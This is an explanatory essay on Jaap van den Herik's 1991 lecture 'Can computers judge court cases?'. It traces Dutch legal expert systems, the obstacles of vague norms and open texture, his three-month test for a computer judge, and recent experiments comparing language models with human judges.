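# Jaap van den Herik's 1991 lecture "Kunnen computers rechtspreken?" (Can computers judge court cases?)

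## Why did a computer chess researcher ask a law faculty whether computers can judge?

On 21 June 1991 the Dutch computer scientist Jaap van den Herik gave his inaugural lecture at the law faculty of Leiden University. An inaugural lecture (*oratie*) is the public address with which a Dutch professor formally accepts a chair. The lecture was titled "Kunnen computers rechtspreken?" ("Can computers judge court cases?"), where *rechtspreken* means deciding a legal dispute with binding authority. Van den Herik answered yes, and according to the Max Euwe Centrum's *Expanded BioGraphy* this caused some upset in the Netherlands.

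### From the chessboard to the thesis

Van den Herik was a mathematician with no legal training. He had chosen mathematics partly because it left time for chess. He told Beuving (2016), in *Het keerpunt van Jaap van den Herik*, that a chemistry student depends on laboratory hours, while a mathematician can work day or night. He took a year off from his studies to play chess full time and won the Dutch student championship in 1968. He then scored 4½ out of 10 at the student world championships in Austria and concluded that he was good but not a top player.

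After graduating, Van den Herik moved to Delft, where he spent half his time teaching analysis and linear algebra and the other half setting up computer science research. A former student wanted to enter a program in the European computer chess championship, and Van den Herik agreed to supervise. He concentrated on endgames because programs of the time were so bad at them that they could not even give mate with king and queen against a bare king. Later he developed techniques for formalizing the much harder mate with bishop and knight, turning what a trained player knows into steps a machine could follow.

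Van den Herik's 1983 doctoral thesis was about computer chess and artificial intelligence. His farewell lecture at Leiden, *De Kracht van de Blinde Vlek* ("The Power of the Blind Spot", 2021), describes it as the first Dutch dissertation on AI. He also recalled that most of the reactions came from people who had read only its forecast that a program would play better than the human world champion before 2000. Grandmaster Genna Sosonko was his only supporter. Grandmaster Hein Donner did not believe the forecast, and neither did Max Euwe, a former world champion who had coached him. His supervisor, Adriaan de Groot, did not believe it either. De Groot was a psychologist whose 1946 book *Het denken van den schaker* (*Thought and Choice in Chess*) was an experimental study of how chess players think.

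### The dispute over intuition

De Groot made his objection at the thesis defence on 21 June 1983, eight years to the day before the Leiden lecture. He spoke last, and the rector gave him extra minutes. He argued that beating the world champion takes intuition and that nobody can program intuition, so no computer will ever beat the world champion.

In 2021 Van den Herik recalled denying the second premise of this argument. He remembered saying that intuition rests on knowledge stored in the unconscious or subconscious, and that one of the tasks of AI is to make that knowledge explicit. The rector closed the session by declaring a draw. Two weeks later the magazine *Intermediair* asked Van den Herik to comment on an article by De Groot about chess players' intuition, "or: Van den Herik's blind spot", which is where the farewell lecture got its title.

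Aernout Schmidt, a legal scholar who worked with Van den Herik at Leiden, gives a more cautious version in a footnote to *Ought Computers Adjudicate?* (2007). According to Schmidt, Van den Herik raised two possibilities in 1983 but did not claim that intuition can be modelled. One was that a program might contain intuition implicitly, because intuition is inherent in the knowledge the program holds. The other was that a program might not need intuition to play at world championship level, in which case De Groot's first premise is false and his second no longer matters.

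Both accounts may be accurate, since Schmidt seems to have the thesis in mind and Van den Herik was remembering a live argument, where people tend to put things more boldly. But the bolder version dates from 38 years later, after events had proved the forecast right, so Schmidt's footnote is probably the safer guide to what Van den Herik claimed in 1983. In law, if a machine needs the expert's hidden knowledge in explicit form, a computer judge is impossible until somebody has written down how judges weigh a case. But if intuition is dispensable, a computer might reach good decisions by a method no judge uses.

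The forecast came true on 11 May 1997, when IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. Schmidt notes that Van den Herik also won a bet on the matter with the chess player Hans Böhm. Deep Blue owed its strength mainly to searching huge numbers of positions, which fits the second of the two 1983 possibilities better than a programme of making intuition explicit. The match took place six years after the Leiden lecture, so the audience in 1991 did not yet know whether Van den Herik's best-known prediction would come true.

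### A chair in legal informatics

The word "computer" first came up in the board of the Leiden law faculty in the late 1980s. The dean, Alfred van Staden, asked the Leiden University Fund for an endowed chair in legal informatics, and Queen Beatrix approved it. Van den Herik started on 1 June 1988, working one day a week. He was already professor of computer science at Maastricht and had worked in Leiden's computer science department since 1984.

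In November 1988 the chairman of the university's executive board asked Van den Herik about his inaugural lecture. Van den Herik answered that he knew chess thoroughly but still had to learn law, which would take three years. Leiden required new professors to give the lecture within one year. The two men agreed on 21 June 1991, which left him a little over two and a half years.

By his own account, van den Herik moved from "Can computers play chess?" to "Can computers judge court cases?" while the university was still considering his appointment, and he kept the new question to himself because he knew it was audacious. His model was Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which starts with the question of whether machines can think and replaces it with a test of whether an interrogator can tell a machine's typed answers from a person's.

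Van den Herik lacked a legal counterpart to De Groot's experimental study of what chess players do when they choose a move. He looked for a book on how judges think and found surprisingly little. There was plenty of legal philosophy, and he read it like a first-year law student: Wiarda on the ways judges find the law, Nieuwenhuis on how judges reach and justify a decision, Ronald Dworkin's *Law's Empire*, and Kevin Ashley's thesis on modelling argument from precedents. He encountered the notions of a vague norm (a standard such as "reasonable" that takes judgment to apply in each case) and of open texture (the way even a plain term such as "vehicle" leaves some unforeseen cases unsettled).

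He also had colleagues who knew the subject, since the law school had started a research programme on applying computer science to law in 1986, two years before he arrived. Schmidt, Hage and colleagues, including Van den Herik, described the programme in *Onderzoek op het gebied van de rechtsinformatica te Leiden*. Its aim was to find explicit decision procedures for getting from the facts of a case to a legal decision. They distinguished three bodies of knowledge that a computer program would need: the legal sources, the method by which lawyers use those sources, and the ways of describing a case. They had the least to offer on the lawyers' method. They wrote that explicit knowledge of how lawyers evaluate was largely missing, so for the time being a system had to leave an important part of the weighing to its user.

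### How a legal expert system worked

This group built legal expert systems, also called knowledge systems, which apply explicitly written legal knowledge, usually if-then rules, to the facts of a case. A developer reads the statute, questions an expert and writes the result as rules in a knowledge base. A separate, general program called the inference engine combines the rules.

British pension law gives a small example. Trevor Bench-Capon and Frans Coenen discussed it at a conference in Leiden in December 1990, in a paper printed in the proceedings edited by van Noortwijk, Schmidt and Winkels (1991), *Legal Knowledge Based Systems*. Rewritten as rules, the provisions come to this:

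- Rule 1: if the claimant is a man, then the pensionable age is 65.
- Rule 2: if the claimant is a woman, then the pensionable age is 60.
- Rule 3: if the claimant was over pensionable age on 5 July 1948 and meets the other prescribed conditions, then the claimant has a right to a Category C retirement pension.

Suppose a clerk wants to know whether a woman born on 1 March 1885 has this right. The engine looks for a rule whose "then" part answers the question and finds rule 3. It must now check each "if" in that rule. The first depends on the pensionable age, which the engine finds using rules 1 and 2. No rule supplies the claimant's sex or date of birth, so the program prompts the clerk for them. Rule 2 gives a pensionable age of 60, and the claimant was 63 on the relevant day, so the first condition holds. The program checks the other conditions in the same way. If they also hold, it reports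 that she has the right to the pension, and it can print the rules it used as an explanation. A man born on the same day fails at rule 3, because he was 63 and the pensionable age for men is 65.

The Leiden group wrote its systems in Prolog, a programming language with this kind of search built in. When one line of reasoning fails, Prolog backs up and tries another. By then, the British Nationality Act project had shown that programmers could write legislation as executable code.

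An expert would take a shortcut here and remember just two cut-off dates of birth, one for men and one for women. Bench-Capon and Coenen advised against coding the shortcut. If Parliament made the pension ages equal, a programmer could change rules 1 and 2 in a minute, but the merged version would no longer show which part came from which section of the Act. This mattered in practice because British Coal, whose compensation claims they used as a test case, had to take account of 10 to 20 court judgments a year in its own cases alone.

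All the terms in the example are numbers, dates or simple facts. If the statute had said "suitable work" instead of "65", the program would have needed either many more rules or an answer from the clerk, which would leave the judgment to a human. The Leiden group tried writing more rules. By 1988, LEIDRAAD, its system for carrying out the Dutch unemployment insurance act, included an implementation of "suitable work".

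### The Dutch systems before 1991

Van den Herik later named four other Dutch systems from these years, including Pallas ex Machina and PROLEXS. Pallas ex Machina came from Schmidt's 1987 thesis at Leiden and dealt with the conditional release of prisoners. Schmidt and colleagues described it as an investigation of how far one can automate such legal decisions. PROLEXS began at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam in 1986. According to a *Book Review* (1995) of a thesis from the project, it aimed to build a system to advise tenants on Dutch landlord and tenant law.

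TESSEC, a system from Twente, handled claims under the General Assistance Act, the Dutch law on basic welfare. Several studies found that it could improve officials' decisions, but Svensson reports that municipalities did not adopt it and that its development stopped.

JURICAS came from Erasmus University in Rotterdam, and its makers avoided the label "expert system". De Mulder, van Noortwijk and colleagues argued in *Knowledge Systems and Law* that lawyers did not have enough empirical knowledge of law to build one. They built "advice systems" instead, which made sure that users went through all the relevant criteria and left the responsibility with them. Two lawyers at a Dutch social security service used JURICAS to write their own system for processing benefit requests. Van der Wees (1992), in *Juricas*, dates its introduction to May 1991, the month before the Leiden lecture.

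All four supported people who dealt with legal knowledge. Van den Herik said in 2021 that getting a computer to do the legal weighing itself had not yet been an accepted subject of research.

By then the field was large enough to need an organization. In 1989 Kees de Vey Mestdagh suggested founding JURIX, a Dutch-Belgian foundation for research on legal expert systems, to Van den Herik, who became its chairman. JURIX counted as its first conference a 1988 meeting in Amsterdam where ten Dutch university groups described their approaches. Its third, held in Leiden in December 1990, was about the aims of the field as a whole. The Leiden group, including Van den Herik, gave a paper there on how research aims had changed. As van Noortwijk and colleagues summarized it, the field was moving away from general research on complete systems and towards more specific goals. Six months later, Van den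 Herik asked the law faculty a much more general question, whether computers can judge court cases.

### Who had asked before

Others had already asked this question. The American law professor Anthony D'Amato had worked out the idea at length in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977). In 1986 Corien Prins, one of van den Herik's colleagues at Leiden, published "De computer op de stoel van de rechter" ("The computer in the judge's seat") in a Dutch journal for the judiciary.

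D'Amato mainly asked whether computers should judge cases. He assumed that legal theorists had succeeded in making the law fully determinate, so that existing law settles even the hardest case, and then considered what society would gain or lose by letting a machine apply it. His machine was quite unlike the expert systems of the 1980s. Researchers would code thousands of reported cases as lists of facts, perhaps fifty per case, and mark each case +1 if the plaintiff had won or −1 if the defendant had. Multiple regression, a statistical method for estimating how much each fact contributes to the outcome, would then give any new case a score. A positive score would mean that the plaintiff wins, a negative score that the defendant wins, and a score near zero that the precedents are divided. A higher court could review cases with scores between −0.05 and 0.05, and its rulings would go back into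 the data.

Nobody has to know how judges think to build such a regression. It bypasses intuition, much as a chess program would under the second of Van den Herik's 1983 possibilities. But it can use only the facts that somebody has coded, and D'Amato conceded that a human judge might sometimes weigh a fact more finely than the computer. He doubted that the extra refinement was worth years of litigation. He therefore wanted to begin with jurisdiction, procedure and choice of law, where parties spend large sums before any court reaches the substance of their dispute. He thought criminal trials were the worst place to start, because an American jury can acquit a defendant against the letter of the law, and a computer that must follow the law could not offer that protection.

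## What did the lecture say about turning legal reasoning into rules?

Gouda Quint in Arnhem printed the lecture in Dutch in 1991. Schmidt and Bart Verheij have since described its argument in English. Verheij is a mathematician, and Van den Herik supervised his 1996 thesis on argumentation.

### The main claim

According to Schmidt, Van den Herik ended the lecture by predicting that computers will eventually judge cases better than human judges do. He allowed that this might take centuries, but he was willing to bet on it. He also asked, but did not answer, whether people should let computers do this work if they can.

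The prediction is about the quality of decisions and is separate from any forecast of what courts will do, but later summaries tend to merge the two. In its introduction to an interview with Van den Herik, the BNVKI, the Benelux association for artificial intelligence, said he had predicted in 1991 that machines would judge cases and replace judges. That goes further than the prediction Schmidt reports, although the lecture's three-month criterion for a computer judge gives it some support. Van den Herik also wrote a magazine article that June, *Rechtsprekende computers* (1991), with the choice "Big Brother or the better judge" in its subtitle.

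There is a quick argument for answering yes to the lecture's question. Verheij, in *Kunnen computers rechtspreken?*, a set of slides that borrows the lecture's title, lays it out roughly like this:

- The law consists of established rules.
- Judging a case means applying those rules.
- Computers apply rules well and consistently.
- So computers can judge cases well and consistently.

Van den Herik agreed with the conclusion but thought getting there was much harder. He named four obstacles in the lecture. Verheij's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Van den Herik Test* (2007), a dialogue between fictional characters, lists them as the vagueness of norms, the open texture of legal codes, the role of interpretation and the need to maintain the system. The list is Van den Herik's, but the explanations and examples that follow come from Verheij and other writers.

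### Vague norms

A rule-based program needs conditions it can check. If a law uses a vague term such as "suitable work", the program can leave the judgment to its user, or a developer can add rules that define "suitable". Those rules will contain either more vague terms, such as a "reasonable" travelling time, or numbers that the legislature never chose.

The lawyer in Verheij's dialogue argues that the law contains such terms out of necessity, not sloppiness. Dutch contract law, for example, limits the consequences of a contract to what is reasonable and fair, and nobody can list in advance everything that might turn out to be unfair. If that is right, a programmer who replaces the vague term with a precise one has changed the law.

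Schmidt and colleagues, in their account of the Leiden research programme, described the result as a dilemma between triviality and unreliability. A developer writes rules without a particular case in mind. Abstract rules, such as "work is suitable if one can reasonably expect the claimant to do it", are of little use, while concrete rules, such as "work is suitable if it pays at least 80% of the claimant's last wage", are likely to be wrong for some cases.

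The group proposed that a system should detect when it lacks the knowledge to decide. It wanted each experimental system to have one procedure for checking whether it had enough knowledge to decide that a legal term applied, and another for checking whether it had enough to decide that the term did not apply. Cases that passed neither check would go to a human. The group admitted that it could only guess where to set the limits for these checks, since setting them reliably would take complete knowledge of the law.

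This design is sensible for an adviser but insufficient for a judge, who can't send a case back when the norm is vague. In *A Second Coffeehouse Conversation on the Van den Herik Test* (2021), Verheij points out that a legal question can have more than one answer, and that somebody must still give a reasonable one in time.

In *Juristen & digitalisering*, a review of a report by Anna Berlee, Prins (2020) writes that legal knowledge systems came to be used in taxation, social security, alimony calculations and sentencing. They did not spread much further, mainly because the law has many open norms that are hard to turn into unambiguous computer rules.

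### Open texture

A programmer can usually spot a vague norm by reading the statute. Open texture is harder to spot, because the term looks clear until an awkward case arises. The standard example is a rule banning vehicles from the park, which the legal theorists H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated. A programmer can code it in one line: if something is a vehicle and is in the park, there is a violation.

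The rule clearly applies to cars, but Verheij's lawyer also asks about bicycles, roller skates, airplanes, mobility scooters and a working truck from the Second World War that stands in the park as a memorial. The truck is the most instructive example. It is certainly a vehicle, so anyone who wants to let it stay has to consider what the rule is for, because a better definition of "vehicle" won't help.

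A developer could list the things that count as vehicles, but new things keep appearing. Verheij's example is the Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter with two wheels. The Dutch authorities tolerated it on public roads until a ban took effect at the beginning of 2007. No definition of "vehicle" would have produced the exception that the transport minister promised soon afterwards, which would let people with heart and lung diseases ride it on the pavement during an investigation into traffic safety.

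A rule-based program may also fail to detect a case that its rules don't cover. Suppose a program in Prolog, the language the Leiden group used, has no rule about Segways. It will fail to prove that a Segway is a vehicle and, unless the programmer has planned for this, will treat the failure as a "no". The user then gets a definite answer even though nobody has considered the question.

### Interpretation

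When a rule allows more than one reading, a judge must choose one. Schmidt and colleagues thought that lawyers interpret the rule and describe the case in a single process, using the facts to interpret the rule and the rule to select the facts. A legal expert system splits this process in two. The developer interprets the rule while writing it into the knowledge base, and a user enters the facts months or years later.

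Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher in AI and law, sees this as a basic limit of the method. In *Is the Robot Judge Near?* (2020), he explains that if a rule has several possible readings, somebody must choose one when entering the rules into the system, and the program cannot argue for that choice. It also cannot give reasons for setting a rule aside in exceptional circumstances. Only the user can set the rule aside, by ignoring the program's advice.

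Suppose a rule lets people claim a benefit late if they have a "reasonable excuse", and the designers of the computer system replace this with a seven-day limit. The limit is easy to check, but it ignores the reason for the delay. Two people who are equally late get the same answer, even if one was in hospital and the other forgot. The designers would in effect be interpreting the law for every future claimant before hearing from any of them.

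Such systems can still be useful. Prakken notes that officials applying social security law made many mistakes because the regulations were so long and complicated, and that computers are very good at handling such complexity. The systems worked where the facts were easy to verify and there was little to interpret. Verheij uses a phrase from a review by Edwina Rissland, another researcher in the field, to make the general point that legal reasoning is guided by rules rather than governed by them.

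### Keeping the system up to date

The fourth obstacle is partly ordinary software maintenance. If Parliament changes a pension age, for example, somebody has to edit a number. The Leiden group wanted legal experts to be able to make such changes without a programmer.

Lawyers have no explicit method for working out how a change in the law affects the rest of it. Schmidt and colleagues gave several examples of the questions involved: which other provisions change meaning when a statute changes, when two rulings contradict each other, and when two cases are comparable. Trained lawyers can usually tell by common sense, but a program needs a procedure. When a leading court reverses its position, some older case law loses its force although nobody has deleted it. A system built on those older rulings will keep applying them with the consistency that was supposed to be its strength.

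On 1 August 1993, a new act replaced the criterion of "suitable work" in Dutch disability law with "generally accepted work". A developer could enter the new words in a minute, but a detailed model of how courts had interpreted the old words would be a poor guide to the new ones, on which the courts had not yet ruled.

Schmidt later added a constitutional reason to take maintenance seriously. Under the separation of powers, judges must respond to new legislation, so a computer judge would need a design that lets the legislature change its behaviour. He thought this was feasible, using either maintenance algorithms or officials who maintain the system. That may be right for statutes, but it is less clear for case law, where almost every update requires interpretation and the third obstacle therefore applies again.

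### Creating law and empathy

Eight years later, van den Herik (1999) returned to the subject in a chapter whose title, *Computers kunnen rechtspreken* ("Computers can judge cases"), turned his question into a statement. According to Verheij, the chapter identified two further obstacles, empathy and the creation of law.

Courts sometimes go beyond the rules they have. In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court decided that a person can steal electricity, although the criminal code covered only the theft of tangible objects. Nothing about the case was vague, so a program with the rule "theft requires a tangible object" would have acquitted.

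Schmidt doubts that much would have been lost if the court had done the same, since the legislature would then have had to fix the code democratically. This seems a good answer in criminal law, where people should be able to know in advance what is punishable. It is less convincing in a dispute between two private parties, because one of them will lose the case even if the legislature later changes the law.

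Verheij's characters instead point out that researchers can reconstruct the reasoning in a landmark ruling afterwards, once the principles and value judgments behind it are explicit, but can't predict the ruling. The computer scientist in the dialogue replies that people can't predict it either, so it would be odd to demand this of a machine. The machine should be judged on whether it can decide such a case acceptably. That is a fair reply, but the machine still needs a source of new principles, and a fixed set of rules does not provide one.

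Opinions on empathy differ more sharply. Schmidt argues that a court owes the parties accurate feedback, and that a badly reasoned judgment is poor feedback however much empathy the judge shows. The legal scholar Eric Tjong Tjin Tai, whom Prins quotes, says an algorithm would have to be able to feel pain before it could judge. In his view, algorithms don't know what it is to live in the world and cannot share the concerns of a society.

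The two may be talking about different things. Empathy might help a judge understand what happened and what is at stake. If so, a program without it will make worse decisions, and Van den Herik's prediction is doubtful. Or empathy might matter because people want a fellow human to hear them. Then the objection would stand even if the program's decisions were perfect, but it would be about whether computers should judge, not whether they can.

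### De Wildt's model of "suitable work"

The Leiden group also used experiments to test how much of a vague norm one can write down. Its first doctoral student, Jaap de Wildt, worked on "suitable work" in the Unemployment Insurance Act, the term that determines which job offers an unemployed person may turn down.

The approach came from Hans Franken, who worked alongside Van den Herik as professor of information technology law. Franken advocated jurimetrics, the measurement of legal decisions. In his 1973 thesis, he had used statistics to estimate the weight of each consideration in the public prosecutor's policy on one article of the road traffic act. De Wildt did something similar with judges, examining what a court had done with the word "suitable" rather than asking experts what it means.

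In his thesis, *Rechters en vage normen* ("Judges and Vague Norms", 1993), De Wildt asked whether one can adequately describe a court's decision on a legal concept as a function of the features of the case, and how far one can derive general rules from such decisions. Van den Herik summarized the results in his farewell lecture. De Wildt analysed 104 rulings of the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest Dutch court for social security. He made an extensive model for disputes about the wage and about the nature and level of the work, and a smaller one for disputes about geography. He found seven significant factors. The resulting knowledge system reached the same decision as the court in 98 cases.

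That is 94%, which Van den Herik called a particularly satisfactory result for a first study. He mentions only one set of rulings, so De Wildt seems to have built and tested the system on the same 104 cases. If so, the figure shows how well the system fits decisions De Wildt had already seen, and its score on new ones would probably be lower. Even if each of the seven factors could take only two values, there would be 128 possible combinations, more than the number of rulings, so the court cannot have shown how it would decide all of them. The usual remedy is to build the system on, say, 70 rulings and test it on the other 34.

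The figure also lacks a baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that the court had found the work suitable in 80 of the 104 cases. A program that always answered "suitable" would then have matched the court in 80 cases, and De Wildt's system would have matched it in 18 more.

De Wildt's first question was about description, and fit is still a reasonable measure for answering it. One court's rulings on one vague norm were regular enough that a short list of factors reproduced nearly all of them. This counts against the view that the way judges apply vague norms cannot be described, but it is only weak evidence of how the system would have handled a new, 105th case.

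Jeanette Quast then asked, in *Computers en vage normen* ("Computers and Vague Norms", 1996), whether a description of how to apply one vague norm could also serve for others. Her system, LEIDRAAD, became a general model for handling a case, with separate modules for selecting the points in dispute, reasoning about them and explaining the outcome. Van den Herik considers it an unrecognized breakthrough. Presumably, though, somebody would still have to find the relevant factors for each new norm, as De Wildt had done for "suitable work".

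### A neural network for the same concept

Prakken recalls that in the year of the lecture, Van Opdorp and colleagues at the Computer/Law Institute of the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam tried a very different method on the same term. They applied neural networks to case law on whether a job offered to an unemployed person was suitable.

A neural network has many adjustable weights. Developers feed it the coded facts of a past case, compare its output with what the court decided, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over many cases until the outputs are mostly right, without anyone having to write a rule for when work is suitable.

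So the network avoids the problem of vague norms in much the same way as D'Amato's regression would have. A lawyer can read the seven factors in De Wildt's system and object that one is irrelevant or that an eighth is missing, but can't do the same with a network's weights. As Verheij explains, a trained network's outcomes are often correct, but the reasons for them are not available, and the law requires judges to justify their decisions. A network also depends on past rulings as much as a rule-based model does, so a change in the law would leave it equally out of date.

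### From rules to comparable cases

By 1993, when Eduard Oskamp began his doctoral research in the Leiden group, Van den Herik had concluded that law was difficult to express as rules. Adding heuristics, or rules of thumb, had not been enough to solve this problem. He wanted the work to become more empirical.

Oskamp's project was about sentencing, and the research centre of the Ministry of Justice paid for it. The ministry was worried about unequal sentences in essentially equal cases. One of the triggers was a 1989 publication by Leijten about two almost identical prosecutions, in which a driver's gross negligence had killed two children. The cases ended completely differently.

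Oskamp used case-based reasoning. Such a system stores past cases with their features and outcomes. Given a new case, it retrieves the most similar ones, starts from their outcomes, adjusts for the differences, and later adds the new case to its store. His 1998 thesis, *Computerondersteuning bij straftoemeting* ("Computer Support in Sentencing"), was about developing such a database. As the title indicates, the database was meant to support judges, who would still do the sentencing.

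Prakken gives an example of how a comparison of this kind can handle an undefined norm. One test in data protection law is whether a new use of personal data is compatible with the purpose for which they were collected. The statute does not define "compatible" but lists factors to weigh, such as how sensitive the data are and how close the new purpose is to the old one. Suppose a court has allowed one such use, and in a new case the data are less sensitive and the purposes are closer. Both differences favour allowing the new use, so the system proposes that result and can explain why. If the safeguards for the person concerned are also weaker, the differences no longer all favour allowing it, and the system presents arguments for and against.

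Comparing cases therefore helps considerably with vague norms, and unlike a neural network it provides reasons. It helps less with open texture. One can compare a Segway with a bicycle or a mobility scooter, but somebody has to decide whether the relevant similarity is the motor, the speed or the rider's health. Interpretation likewise moves from the wording of the rules to the choice of factors. Maintenance becomes easier as long as new rulings agree with old ones, because one can just add them. When a court changes course, somebody still has to notice that the older cases no longer count, and past cases don't help a court that wants to break with them.

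Sentencing posed a further difficulty because past cases could conflict. A database that contained both of Leijten's cases would return two contradictory outcomes for a third driver. It would expose the inequality without showing which sentence was right. In a 2005 thesis on euthanasia decisions, also supervised by Van den Herik, Fred Hamburg used Oskamp's scheme to argue that two leading Supreme Court rulings contradicted each other.

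According to Leiden University's *Jaap van den Herik in Universiteit van Vlaanderen podcast on computers* (2020), Van den Herik had come to expect that computers would reach good judgments by searching through judges' decisions in comparable cases, with people still watching the results closely.

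## Would three months of flawless advice make a computer a judge?

On page 33 of the printed lecture, Van den Herik gave a criterion for when a computer has become a judge. Schmidt translates it as "after three months of impeccable computer-adjudication advice, the computer becomes the adjudicator". In Verheij's translation, a computer that "gives flawless legal advice for three months" is the judge. Both translations add that this holds no matter what either thinks of it, presumably meaning the computer and the human judge it advises. Verheij named the criterion the Van den Herik test.

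The sentence combines three claims: that such a computer can judge cases, that courts will let it, and that its decisions are then binding judgments. Some of these can be true while others are false. Suppose a law clerk drafts every judgment for three months and the judge signs them all unchanged. The clerk has shown the ability to judge cases, and the judge has in practice stopped deciding them. But the clerk still has no authority, so a judgment with only the clerk's signature would not be binding.

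According to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, a US federal court upheld the immunity of a judge who had allegedly left a whole ruling to AI. If the allegation is true, the judge kept the office even though AI did the work.

Of the two translators, Verheij treats the sentence as a test that a machine might pass, while Schmidt reads it as a prediction, which he doubts, about how social institutions respond to innovation. Schmidt also reports that Van den Herik tentatively mentioned 2984, presumably an allusion to Orwell, as the year when computers would judge better than people, so the three months may be a long way off.

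### Turing's test and Volokh's

One of Verheij's characters calls the criterion an analogy with Turing's test. Both depend only on the machine's answers. But Turing's machine only has to pass for a person, so it may make mistakes, and Turing even expected it to fake some errors in arithmetic. The criterion requires three months of flawless advice, which would be inhuman. Another difference is that Turing's test has no consequences for anyone's job.

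The American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a more forgiving test in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). A program and, say, ten average performers would do the same ten tasks, and a panel of about ten experts would grade the results without knowing which came from the machine. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. Volokh calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the railroad worker in the folk story who raced a steam drill. What counts as average depends on the job, so a program meant for the US Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges.

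On questions of law, the experts would ask which opinion persuades them. Volokh prefers this to asking which one is correct, because lawyers often find several answers defensible. A program that can write persuasive briefs could then decide a case by writing the best opinion it can for each possible result and choosing the result whose opinion is most persuasive. Suppose a tenant's claim could succeed, fail or succeed in part, and the three opinions score 60, 45 and 70 for persuasiveness. The program would then award part of the claim.

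Persuasive arguments can mislead, so Volokh would fill the panel with retired judges, who have decades of practice in resisting advocates. That should work against crude rhetoric. The safeguard is less reassuring if developers tune a program to persuade this kind of panel, because the program might then learn what retired judges tend to overlook. For fact-finding, Volokh wants a different test, using recorded testimony from cases in which the truth is known.

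### Who decides what is flawless?

Volokh's panel fills a gap in the Van den Herik test, which has no one to decide whether the advice is flawless. If advice counts as flawless when it matches the human judge's decision, a computer could at best equal the judge, but Van den Herik had predicted that computers would do better. Another standard is that no higher court overturns the advice, but most parties never appeal, so most of it would go unexamined. A panel of experts could examine all of it, although experts disagree.

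*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading written legal answers, reports that the same German law exam can receive grades several points apart on an 18-point scale. When 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, one professor's grades had an intraclass correlation of 0.58 with the others', where 1 would be perfect agreement. A scoring guide would probably increase agreement, but judges may disagree more about court cases than professors do about exam essays, since parties tend to settle the clear cases.

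Even a perfect adviser could fail because its examiner makes mistakes. If the examiner wrongly objects to one piece of sound advice in a hundred, the adviser has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without an objection.

It is easier to ask experts which of two answers is better. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas et al., 2026), 16 US professors of contract law wrote 40 questions and answered them. They then compared anonymous answers from colleagues and from large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. Over 2,918 comparisons, the models won about 75% of the time against human answers and did about as well as the best professor. The models comfortably passed this test, which is close to Volokh's. However, the task was to give students short answers, with no evidence to weigh or parties to hear, and a better answer can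 still contain a flaw.

Using another machine as the examiner doesn't obviously solve the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the exam for membership of the Polish National Board of Appeal and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade their work. GPT-4o gave one of the models 85 points. It rated the use of legal provisions and the logic far more highly than the human examiners did, and it missed many of the weaknesses they found. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may grade better, but human examiners would have to check whether they do.

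### How much a perfect run proves

Suppose the experts did agree on what counts as a correct answer, and a system was right as often as De Wildt's, which matched the court in 98 of 104 cases (94%). If new cases were equally hard and independent of each other, the chance of 100 correct answers in a row would be (98/104)^100, or about 0.3%. So a system that does get 100 in a row right very probably has a lower error rate than De Wildt's.

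A perfect run is much weaker evidence against a small error rate. A system that is wrong in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of answering 300 in a row correctly. By the usual statistical convention, 300 correct answers therefore do not rule out an error rate of about 1%. If a court then let the system decide 10,000 such cases a year, about 100 decisions could be wrong.

The number of cases matters more than the number of months:

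| Cases in three months | Chance that a system with De Wildt's success rate gets them all right | Error rate that a perfect run still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 26% |
| 30 | 17% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 300 | practically zero | 1% |

In a court with only ten suitable cases in three months, the system would pass more often than not. The assumption that cases are equally difficult is also generous, because an unusual case like the memorial truck in the park may not come up within three months, and a new statute may take effect in the fourth month.

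Human judges would do no better on such a test. A judge who is wrong in 1% of cases has the same 5% chance of deciding 300 cases without an error. Volokh avoids this double standard by comparing computers with average performers, but this means openly accepting some wrong decisions.

### A language model and 31 federal judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) compared GPT-4o with real judges by repeating an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges. The judges had to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, based on a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the four versions of the case, the defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision was either consistent with precedent or not. A judge who strictly follows the law should respond to the precedent and ignore how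 the defendant is portrayed.

The portrait influenced the judges, and they felt less bound by the precedent. GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of the portrait, much as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to take sympathy into account. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

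*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and the two authors edited, suggests that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. Failed prompts are weak evidence for that, because developers can also change a model's behaviour by training it differently.

A later experiment found the same pattern. Posner described it in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers. The experiment was on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Choice of law was one of the areas where D'Amato had wanted to start in 1977.

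If flawless advice means following precedent, GPT-4o did better than the judges, many of whom would fail the Van den Herik test. If it means advising as an experienced judge would, GPT-4o failed. Posner and Saran think the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on very old disputes about the nature of law.

In his lecture, Posner leaned towards the judges. He argued that the models resemble law students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But students may be unfit for the bench for reasons this experiment did not measure, such as having no experience with witnesses. It is also hard to defend a judge who is swayed by sympathy unrelated to the legal question, because the next defendant may have the same case and a less appealing life story. Departing from precedent is easier to defend, since courts sometimes correct bad law that way. But with 31 judges and four versions,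 the experiment averaged fewer than eight judges per version, too few to tell whether they had good reasons for departing from precedent.

### Would courts hand over the work?

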